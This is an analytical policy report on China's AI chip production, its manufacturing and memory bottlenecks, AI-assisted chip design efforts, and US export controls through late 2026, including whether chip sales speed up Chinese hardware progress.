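China already has enough AI chips to run design agents on a large scale. Its bigger problem is manufacturing, because its fabs lack the best machines and its AI chips lack advanced memory.

### Where Chinese AI chips stand

Huawei, the telecoms and smartphone company, leads the industry with its Ascend chips. The current Ascend 950 family has two versions with the same computing dies. The 950PR is for reading prompts, which depends mainly on computing speed. The 950DT, planned for late 2026, is for writing answers and has memory 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR's.

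Both versions do about half as many 8-bit calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, according to Epoch AI's figures. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as a 950 at 4-bit calculations. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 does only 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips' memories deliver the same amount of data per dollar.

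Huawei's chips are probably further behind in practice than on paper, because its software is less mature. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025) that the older Ascend 910C has about 80% of the H100's computing power on paper, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it delivered only 60% of the H100's performance. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

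Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 Ascend 910Cs, and Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 of these systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). The next system links up to 8,192 chips. Chips that are far apart in that system have to share connections, so its speed will depend heavily on how well the software places related work on nearby chips.

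Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the price of its 950DT AI chip by 60%, citing a shortage of components. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of them, half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Other Chinese companies are growing too. Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to a US House committee in April. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that Alibaba has delivered more than 100,000 of its own. Chan puts Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market at 41% in 2025, and says Huawei made about half of those sales. Eric Xu of Huawei now says the company's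 Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

A widely used estimate by McGuire is that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These percentages are from the more generous of McGuire's two scenarios for Huawei. McGuire multiplied the number of each chip that the companies might make by the chip's rated computing power. Epoch AI later made its own estimate, based on how much memory Huawei could obtain.

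| Estimate | Huawei's AI chips in 2026 | Nvidia's AI chips in 2026 | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 6.75 million | Under 3% in 2026, 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | Under 4% in 2026 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 5.9 million | About 0.5% in 2026, 1% in 2028 |

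Epoch AI's main estimate is that Huawei makes 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, each equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100, and 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each equivalent to about 0.5. Together they equal about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million, so Huawei's total is 3.8% of Nvidia's. The number of Huawei chips is uncertain, partly because Epoch AI had to guess how much memory Huawei smuggles, but even the top of Epoch AI's range is only 6%.

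Estimates for 2025 differ much more. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone made 800,000. McGuire's aggressive assumption was also 800,000, so the 4% figure looks more realistic now than it did in 2025.

The 2% for 2027 may be too low, because that scenario assumes Huawei makes four million chips, all of them Ascend 950s. Huawei has since moved the launch of the Ascend 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027, according to Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, a report in Chinese state media. Huawei says each generation doubles the computing power of the last. If half of the four million chips were 960s, their total computing power would be 50% higher, or about 3% of Nvidia's. But an earlier launch doesn't add factory capacity, and Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap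 forward again*, reports that Huawei admits supply cannot keep up.

These estimates leave out China's other chipmakers, as well as Google and AMD on the American side. Even if all Chinese companies together made twice as much computing power as Huawei, the total would be about 8% of Nvidia's.

### Printing fine patterns without EUV

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy EUV machines, so it has to print its finest patterns with DUV light. A single DUV exposure can't print lines much less than 80 nm apart, measured from the centre of one line to the next. To print lines 40 nm apart, a fab can print every second line, then print the lines in between with another mask. If the second pattern lands 4 nm off, gaps that should all be 20 nm wide alternate between 16 and 24 nm. Finer patterns need still more steps, which take up machine time and create more chances for error.

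Suppose a chip has ten critical layers, each needs four patterning steps, and each step ruins 1% of the chips. Then 67% survive, compared with 90% if each layer needed only one step. Better process control could reduce alignment errors. If that halved the losses per step, 82% would survive and the fab would get 22% more working chips, though it would still have to do all 40 steps.

Better mask correction can help the printed shapes match the intended ones, but it can't reduce the smallest spacing that DUV light can print in one exposure. Using several masks per layer gives SMIC more masks to correct, so calculating the corrections faster is useful to it.

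The patterning limit restricts how many transistors SMIC can fit on a chip. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million per square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should be about 20% denser than its current one, but Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold lead through 2030. Power efficiency is also a problem. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a phone processor made by SMIC had become denser but was still much less power-efficient than foreign rivals.

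Better circuits could make up for some of this. If AI reduced the standard-cell area of every circuit by 15%, as OpenAI reports for Jalapeño's multiplier, about 18% more circuits would fit in the same space. That would be almost as good as moving to SMIC's next process. A whole chip would gain less, and Nvidia can use the same methods on a process that is twice as dense.

Huawei's own approach is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two stacked dies. Huawei reports that this makes its 2026 phone processor 54% denser, counting the transistors in both layers. Stacking also shortens the path for some signals. A large AI chip is much harder to stack because it produces far more heat and both of its large dies have to work, so Epoch AI expects Huawei's first stacked Ascend AI chip in 2030. AI-assisted design could be especially valuable for stacked chips because engineers have little experience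 deciding which parts of each circuit go on which layer.

China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. A laboratory in Shenzhen has a prototype, but Chan expects commercial use to be years away.

### Yield and cost at SMIC

SMIC does not publish its yields. An opinion piece from Asia Society says its 5 nm-class process has about a third of the yield of TSMC's and is 40 to 50% more expensive. If the higher cost is per wafer, each working chip costs more than four times as much as one from TSMC. In an illustrative example, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's phone chips work. At that yield and a chip size of 137 mm², SMIC would have about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, using the simple yield formula.

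At that defect density, 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, compared with 35% of 400 mm² dies. This probably explains why Huawei built the Ascend 950 from two dies of about 400 mm², instead of the two dies of about 665 mm² used in the 910C. A wafer has room for about 143 of the 400 mm² dies. The table shows how many complete chips each wafer would yield if Huawei tests the dies before pairing them. The second row uses an assumed TSMC yield of 67% at this size, which corresponds to 0.1 defects per square centimetre.

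| Starting point | Share of dies that work | AI chips per wafer | With 20% fewer defects | With half the defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's example | 35% | 25 | 31 | 42 |
| A third of TSMC's yield | 22% | 16 | 22 | 34 |

No chipmaker has published how much AI alone reduces defects, but a 20% reduction seems plausible for a fab that still has many. That would give SMIC 23 to 35% more working chips from the same wafers and cut the cost of each by 19 to 26%. Halving the defects would raise output and cut costs much more, but would probably take better machines and years of experience as well as AI. These gains are smaller if Huawei can sell dies with a few faulty blocks.

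SMIC needs the extra chips, since it ran at 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and is raising prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Better design tools would not relieve this constraint much, because 15 companies already want more wafers than SMIC can supply.

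New production lines could increase China's chip output far more than AI could. Chan cites a report that SMIC, its smaller rival Hua Hong and fabs linked to Huawei want to increase advanced production fivefold within one to two years, from 20,000 wafers to 100,000. Chan gives the first number as wafers per year, but it is probably per month, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year and making just 20 million phone chips would take about 62,000 wafers at a 70% yield.

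### High-bandwidth memory

Epoch AI considers HBM, the stacked memory in most AI chips, the main limit on Huawei's output. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before US restrictions took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggled memory and on two Chinese makers, CXMT and the smaller XMC. In 2026, the two makers can supply enough memory for only about 240,000 Ascend 950DT chips.

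Chan instead names advanced fab capacity as the main bottleneck. Both views can be right, because the two versions of the Ascend 950 need different memory. The 950DT needs HBM. The 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's expected output for 2026, probably uses a slower and more common type, so its production depends more on SMIC. Huawei also had a stock of dies made by TSMC, so for a time memory was scarcer than computing dies.

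Better process control could raise the output of HBM. If a stack has eight layers and each has a 97% chance of surviving the stacking process, 78% of stacks work. At 99% per layer, 92% work, which gives 18% more memory.

Even a larger gain would not change Huawei's position much. If AI helped the Chinese makers get a third more memory from each wafer, about the gain Samsung achieved with HBM4, Huawei could make 80,000 more 950DTs in 2026, equal to about 40,000 H100s or 0.2% of Nvidia's output. In 2028, with the same improvement, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would rise from about 1% of Nvidia's to 1.3%.

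New capacity also matters more for HBM. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Nvidia would then have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, down from 73 times. But Nvidia's chips will also do more computing per gigabyte of memory, so Huawei's weaker chips will account for more of its disadvantage.

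Chip designers and programmers can reduce the need for fast memory. Huawei did this by designing the 950PR for a task that requires less of it. Compression methods such as TurboQuant also let a chip handle longer texts or more users with the same memory, but Nvidia's customers can use them too.

### Equipment, design software and foreign fabs

US controls also restrict the supply of chipmaking equipment, parts and servicing to advanced Chinese fabs. Chinese suppliers are replacing some of the foreign machines. CSIS reports that they increased their share of the domestic market from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, and reached 40% in etching and thin-film deposition. Much of their equipment is probably for older processes. In *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, Hsiao (2026) finds that China still has a gap in lithography, advanced measuring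 equipment and leading-edge production.

AI could help fabs get more out of the machines they have. Virtual metrology lets them measure fewer wafers, but they still need accurate instruments. AI can also look for early signs of wear, so that engineers can replace a part before it fails, if they can get a spare. If this kept the machine that limits a fab's output running 85% of the time instead of 80%, the fab could process about 6% more wafers.

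EDA software is another weak point, because the leading suppliers are foreign. Huawei said in 2023 that it had developed EDA tools with Chinese partners for processes of 14 nm and above, but its Ascend chips are made on more advanced processes. AI design agents don't remove this dependence, since they run the same simulators and layout programs as human engineers. AI may be more useful for writing Chinese replacements, since language models are good at programming. Developers would still need detailed data from a fab and finished chips to check the software's predictions. AI could speed up this work considerably, but there is too little evidence to say by how much.

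AI can't replace access to foreign fabs. US controls bar Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made abroad, but Huawei got around them for a while. McGuire reports that TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, and Epoch AI says Huawei bought them through another company, Sophgo. Each Ascend 910C chip uses two dies, so Huawei got enough for almost 1.5 million chips, about as many as it is expected to make in 2026. Huawei therefore gained more chips through a single gap in enforcement than AI-assisted manufacturing is likely to add in a year.

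If AI gave SMIC 35% more working chips, better circuits made each chip 5% faster, and Huawei found enough memory for all of them, Huawei's output in 2026 would rise from 3.8% to about 5.4% of Nvidia's. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the gains arrive at once and that Nvidia and TSMC gain nothing from AI in the same period. The increase would matter a lot to Chinese companies that are short of chips, but it would close very little of the gap with Nvidia.

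### AI projects in China

The best-documented Chinese project is QiMeng, at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. The institute reported in 2023 that AI had designed a complete RISC-V processor, with performance similar to that of an Intel 486, a chip family introduced in 1989. *QiMeng* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious plan, to build a language model specialised in processors, with one agent to design the hardware and another to write its software. The researchers hope automated design will beat human design on the same manufacturing process, which would be especially useful to a country that can't buy better machines. In mid-2025, they were in the first of three phases and had built only some of the parts.

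One of those parts writes Verilog. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, found a way to produce training data despite the shortage of public chip designs:

1. They collected about 150,000 pieces of Verilog from the code-sharing site GitHub and had a DeepSeek model describe each in ordinary language.
2. A second DeepSeek model, R1, tried to write the circuit again from the description alone, and recorded its reasoning.
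3. They used 87,000 of the harder examples to train a small model from Alibaba's Qwen series.
4. A program compared R1's circuits with the originals on random inputs. For the last stage of training, they kept 3,100 difficult examples that had passed.
5. The small model practised on these and received a reward only if its circuit matched the original.

The finished model solved 72.9% of the problems in RTLLM, a test of Verilog writing, on the first attempt. DeepSeek-R1, which has almost 100 times as many parameters, scored about eight percentage points lower. But RTLLM's circuits are small, and random inputs can miss errors that a formal proof would find.

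QiMeng's work on software could help Chinese AI chips sooner. Most AI programs are written for Nvidia's chips, and companies have to adapt them to run on Chinese ones. Zhang and colleagues built a translator that combines a language model with a program that repairs its mistakes. It correctly translated 91.7% of their test programs from Nvidia's language to Cambricon's, compared with 48.2% for OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. On paper, the Ascend 910C has 80% of an H100's performance, but DeepSeek measured 60%. If better software closed that gap, every 910C already installed would do a third more work. Some of the gap may come from the hardware, but software can improve without any progress at SMIC.

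Chinese chip companies take part in this research too. One co-author of the paper by Zhu and colleagues works at Cambricon, and Huawei researchers helped develop the placement method, described earlier, that learns from experts' layouts.

At least some of the work runs on imported chips. Zhu and colleagues trained their Verilog model on Nvidia A100s, using eight for 78 hours and then 16 for 127 hours. The US has restricted sales of the A100 to China since October 2022, but the institute could have bought or rented them legally before then. The training took 2,656 A100-hours, equivalent to about 840 hours on an H200, so one server with eight H200s could repeat it in less than five days.

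The project also depends indirectly on Nvidia chips. DeepSeek's models wrote the project's training examples, and The Straits Times reports that leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia hardware. Tasks such as fab defect inspection need far less computing than training these models, so a modest number of Ascend chips could handle them.

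## What US export controls cover

AI-assisted chip work needs chips, software, machines and computing services, and the US controls each of these differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues most of the rules and licences. It reviews some licence applications case by case and applies a presumption of denial to others, meaning it normally refuses them. Many of the rules also cover foreign products made with American technology, so they apply to TSMC in Taiwan and memory makers in South Korea.

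### AI chips

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences to sell China the fastest AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100 |
| October 2023 | New limits also cover the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had adapted for China |
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia then designed for China |
| July and August 2025 | It agrees to license the H20, and Nvidia and AMD agree to hand over 15% of the revenue |
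| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the much faster H200 to approved customers, with 25% going to the government |
| January 2026 | BIS replaces the presumption of denial for H200-class chips with case-by-case review |

Few H20 sales followed the reversal of 2025, because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip.

The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) sets two technical limits. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be below 21,000, and its memory must deliver less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the number of trillions of calculations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each. The H200's TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, at about 20,900. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are far above the TPP limit.

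The seller also has to meet these conditions, among others:

- The exports must not delay orders from US customers or take factory capacity away from chips for them.
- The total computing power shipped to China must not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same product.
- An independent US laboratory must test chips from every shipment.
- The chips must not serve military purposes or weapons of mass destruction, and companies on certain US blacklists must not use them, even remotely.
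- The buyer must screen its cloud customers, and the seller must give BIS a list of planned remote users from China and seven other places.

### The licence records

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records that are normally confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

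EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) names these buyers, here with their subsidiaries:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |

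These add up to 572,000 chips, so other buyers account for about 308,000. The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that BIS capped what each supplier could sell to one customer. Nvidia had applied to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026).

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licences. Being on the list does not automatically make a company a "military end user" under the export rules, which define that term separately.

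In the tables, dated 11 May 2026, BIS marked the entries "Approved, not shipped". In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Nvidia has since said it stopped shipping H200s to China. No later official delivery figure appears to be public.

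The approvals are still large. If all the approved chips had arrived, their rated computing power would have at least equaled that of Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026.

### Rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced AI chip could often rent one abroad. BIS decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how companies such as Megaspeed built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold their capacity to Chinese technology companies.

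BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is a new rule that restricts remote access to advanced chips. According to its text, it took effect on publication, which was 19 November. Reports give different dates for the rule because BIS had filed it for public inspection on 16 November.

The rule applies to exports and transfers of chips rather than to rental contracts. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The data centre can be anywhere. BIS reviews applications case by case, and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed.

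Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. That equals about 760 H200s. By the earlier estimates, 500 chip-design agents need about 300 H200s, so a Chinese chip designer could run them abroad without reaching the threshold. Training a frontier model on 760 H200s would take more than a century. The rule therefore restricts training large models much more than using existing models for chip design.

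The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre later starts to provide more than the threshold to Chinese companies, that change of use can require a licence too. Data centres that were doing so before the rule was published have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

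The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the government's new term for AI. BIS, which is part of the Commerce Department, normally drafts such rules. According to TechSpot, McGuire told The Wall Street Journal that the change showed Commerce had resisted the rule. If he is right, enforcement may depend on which part of the government has the most influence.

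### Chips made abroad for Chinese designers

A Chinese company can also design its own AI chip and have a foreign fab make it, as Huawei did when it obtained TSMC dies through Sophgo. In January 2025, BIS tightened the checks that fabs and packaging companies must make with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under the rule, a fab must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. One way to show this is to have a trusted packaging company confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

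The November 2026 rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer, or its parent company, is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. This matters for AI-assisted design because a better layout is worth much less if the designer can have it made only at SMIC.

### Design software

Broad US restrictions on sales of EDA software to China lasted only about five weeks. In late May 2025, BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell to their Chinese customers. It withdrew the requirement in early July, during trade talks with China.

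Narrower controls remain:

- **The newest transistors:** Since August 2022, BIS has controlled software specially designed for gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC uses at 2 nm.
- **Blacklisted companies:** Suppliers need licences to sell to companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei and SMIC.
- **Advanced chips made in China:** A rule from December 2024 also restricts design software if the supplier knows that the customer will use it to design an advanced chip for production in China.

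Many Chinese companies can therefore still buy ordinary EDA software and have their AI agents run it. The supplier must find out who the customer is and what it is designing. One supplier, Cadence, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to violating export controls and pay more than $140 million over sales linked to a Chinese military university.

AI agents also depend on this software, so bringing back the broad restriction might slow AI-assisted design more than limiting AI chips would. But it would also give Chinese companies a stronger reason to finish their own tools.

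### Equipment and memory

The controls on chipmaking equipment are older and broader. The October 2022 rule already covered some machines as well as AI chips, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The main limits apply to fabs that make advanced memory chips, or logic chips with three-dimensional transistors at 16 or 14 nm and below. Americans also need permission to help such fabs in China, for example by servicing their machines.

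The Netherlands controls exports of ASML's lithography machines. It has never allowed EUV machines to go to China, and it requires licences for the more advanced DUV machines.

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more types of equipment and some software, including software that helps less advanced machines make advanced chips. BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

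The same rule put export controls on HBM, which is why Huawei's stockpile matters so much. It limits how much data a memory stack can deliver per second for its size, and every type of HBM in production at the time exceeded that limit. The rule also covers foreign-made stacks, including those from Samsung and SK hynix.

Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes an exception that allows limited exports to some less advanced fabs under strict conditions. BIS also gave exporters eight new warning signs to look for, such as an order for advanced equipment from a fab that supposedly makes only older chips.

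### End-use controls

Most of these rules restrict a product because of what it is or who buys it. An end-use control restricts a product because of what the buyer will do with it, even if anyone could otherwise buy it.

A US company generally needs no licence to sell ordinary servers for defect inspection to a Chinese fab that makes only 40 nm chips. It does need one if it knows that the servers will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese fab that makes 7 nm chips. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so a company cannot avoid the requirement simply by not asking.

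This control could cover much of the factory AI described earlier, including software that predicts film thickness or corrects masks. It is harder to apply to design because the main restriction concerns work at a fab that produces advanced chips, and most chip designers work in offices far from any fab. The restriction on design software partly fills that gap, but does not cover an AI chip that runs a general language model.

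### Does an H200 licence allow chip design?

The certifications in the January 2026 rule cover military use, weapons of mass destruction and blacklisted companies, but none forbids a buyer to use H200s to design commercial AI chips. The seller must also confirm that no other end-use control prohibits the sale, so a shipment to an advanced fab would still face separate restrictions. However, the rule introduced case-by-case review for some H200-class exports to such fabs.

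BIS can add conditions to an individual licence, and Nvidia says its approvals came with "strict conditions". One of those could concern chip design, but the published rule does not require such a condition.

Such a condition would be hard to enforce. Alibaba designs AI chips, runs data centres and trains language models, so it could use the same H200s for all three. The 300 H200s needed for 500 design agents are 0.4% of the 75,000 that BIS approved for Alibaba. From outside the data centre, an agent writing Verilog would look much like one writing other code.

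BIS could refuse licences to companies that design chips, but that would exclude several of China's largest technology companies. It could instead require buyers to keep records of what they run and let independent inspectors examine them. Inspectors could look for EDA software on connected machines, but a company could move the circuit files and run the software elsewhere. US officials also need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit buyers in China. A ban would be easier to enforce against outside cloud customers, because the seller has to list remote users and BIS could reject known chip designers.

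### AI models

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of the parameters, or weights, of the most advanced closed AI models. The government never enforced it. The November 2026 rule formally removed it, including the control on model weights.

H200 licences carry a narrower restriction. Buyers that rent out computing power, and their customers, must not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the licence application unless BIS agrees. A company therefore could not train a chip-design model on rented H200s and share it with any chipmaker it chose. Read literally, the condition would also stop the company from publishing the model's weights. But it does not apply to models trained on other chips, and BIS would find it hard to prove which chips a company had used.

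According to Wiley, BIS has generally not treated online access to software on a US server as an export, as long as foreign users cannot download the software and receive no controlled technology. AI companies also set their own limits. Since September 2025, Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services, wherever they operate.

### Bills in Congress

Congress is about to vote on further restrictions. The fiscal 2027 defence bill negotiated by the House and Senate includes three bills on chip exports, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

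| Bill | Main purpose | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | In the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make it possible to check where exported AI chips are | In the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Bring allies' controls on chipmaking equipment closer to US controls | In the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access to controlled technology | Passed by the House in January 2026, but not one of the three bills in the defence bill |

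The 18-month ban described in Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) covers chips a generation newer than the H200. Location checks under the Chip Security Act could expose smuggling but would not show whether a buyer uses its chips to design other chips. The MATCH Act could affect China's chip industry more directly because SMIC depends on foreign machines.

The bills gained support after a hearing with Jensen Huang, who stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive in November. Lawmakers from both parties questioned whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export controls, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had already backed the measures on 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports.

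The text came out on 8 December and was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expects Congress to pass the controls within days. The president would then have to sign them, and BIS would probably have to write detailed rules before some of them could take effect.

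## Does selling advanced chips speed up a rival's hardware?

Chinese companies could use imported AI chips to design and make better chips of their own. But an H200 that Alibaba buys from Nvidia may also replace a chip it would have bought from Huawei, which needs customers in order to improve its chips. These effects work in opposite directions, so whether chip sales speed up China's hardware progress depends on which is larger.

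### The argument in five premises

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), on AI competition between the US and China, predicts that advanced models will "compress research and development (R&D) cycles in semiconductors, biotech, and advanced materials". Anthropic expects the country that leads in AI to pull further ahead in these fields too, and wants the US to tighten its chip controls. Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese AI companies, so it would benefit if those companies had fewer chips.

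*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) argues more generally that extra computing power can support more domestic research and development, although it favours limited sales rather than a ban.

Neither source spells out the steps from chip sales to better Chinese hardware. The argument needs five premises:

1. AI speeds up the development of chips and of the processes that make them.
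2. The speedup grows with the computing power that chip developers have.
3. China is short of computing power.
4. Chinese companies would use imported chips, or models trained on them, for chip work.
5. The gains would reach the real bottlenecks in China's chip industry.

Most supporters of export controls worry more about military uses, cyberattacks and competition from Chinese AI models. The controls could therefore be justified even if this argument fails.

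### How well the premises hold

AI speeds up parts of chip development. The effect on a whole programme is smaller, because the chip still takes months to manufacture and test.

More computing power increases the speedup only for some uses. Running existing models takes little computing power, and 10,000 H200 chips could run almost 17,000 design agents at once. Longer searches also bring diminishing returns.

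Training a frontier model is different, because it could occupy about 80,000 H200s for a year. Anthropic's prediction is about advanced models, so it depends mainly on an indirect route, in which a rival uses imported chips to train a better model and that model then does better chip work. The best proprietary models were clearly ahead of the best open-weight ones on the physical-design benchmark. A gap like that would matter to a design team, but better instructions might close part of it.

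China as a whole is short of computing power. *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* (Smith and Burack, 2025) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money has never been the company's problem, but chip bans are. Asia Society reports that the Chinese company Zhipu had to cut new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their earlier level because its servers could not keep up. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the US would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. Phillips-Robins and Tan, who also account for the chips' performance, put US computing power at 9 to 12 times China's.

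In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disputed that this shortage matters. He said that China already had enough computing power for the uses that worry Americans, because it has plenty of electricity and can link large numbers of weaker chips. Patel replied that there is no such threshold, and that any extra computing power helps to train a better model.

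Patel is right about training, but Huang's answer works better for chip design. Even if it took four of China's existing chips to replace one H200, matching 10,000 H200s would take 40,000 chips, less than 1% of the 4.6 million that CSIS counts.

Beijing doesn't seem to think its chip designers urgently need imports either. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Chinese authorities had not approved large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026). At an assumed $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion. Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, so either the count is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold. Several large internet companies did receive about 10,000 chips each, so if chip designers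 had badly needed more, officials could easily have let in a few thousand for them.

Some imported chips would probably help with chip design or manufacturing. Alibaba, for example, designs AI chips and received approval to buy H200s. But Huawei and SMIC cannot legally buy them, because both are on the US Entity List. *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) cites reports that Chinese officials were considering H200s for "advanced AI research and development", while telling AI laboratories to run their finished models on Chinese chips. These reports suggest the imports would mostly be used to train models.

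Imported chips can help a rival design its own chips indirectly, by freeing other chips for design work. If Alibaba moves its chatbots to H200s, its chip designers can use the chips that ran the chatbots before. Asia Society similarly argues that selling American chips to Chinese AI companies would free Huawei's scarce chips for export.

The argument is weakest for manufacturing. SMIC has too little capacity and no EUV machines, and Huawei cannot get enough HBM. AI can raise yields, but it needs few chips to do so. Anthropic itself writes that without EUV, Chinese chipmakers will be unable to make enough good chips to challenge the US lead. If so, a better AI model would not help them much unless it helped China build its own EUV machines, which would take years.

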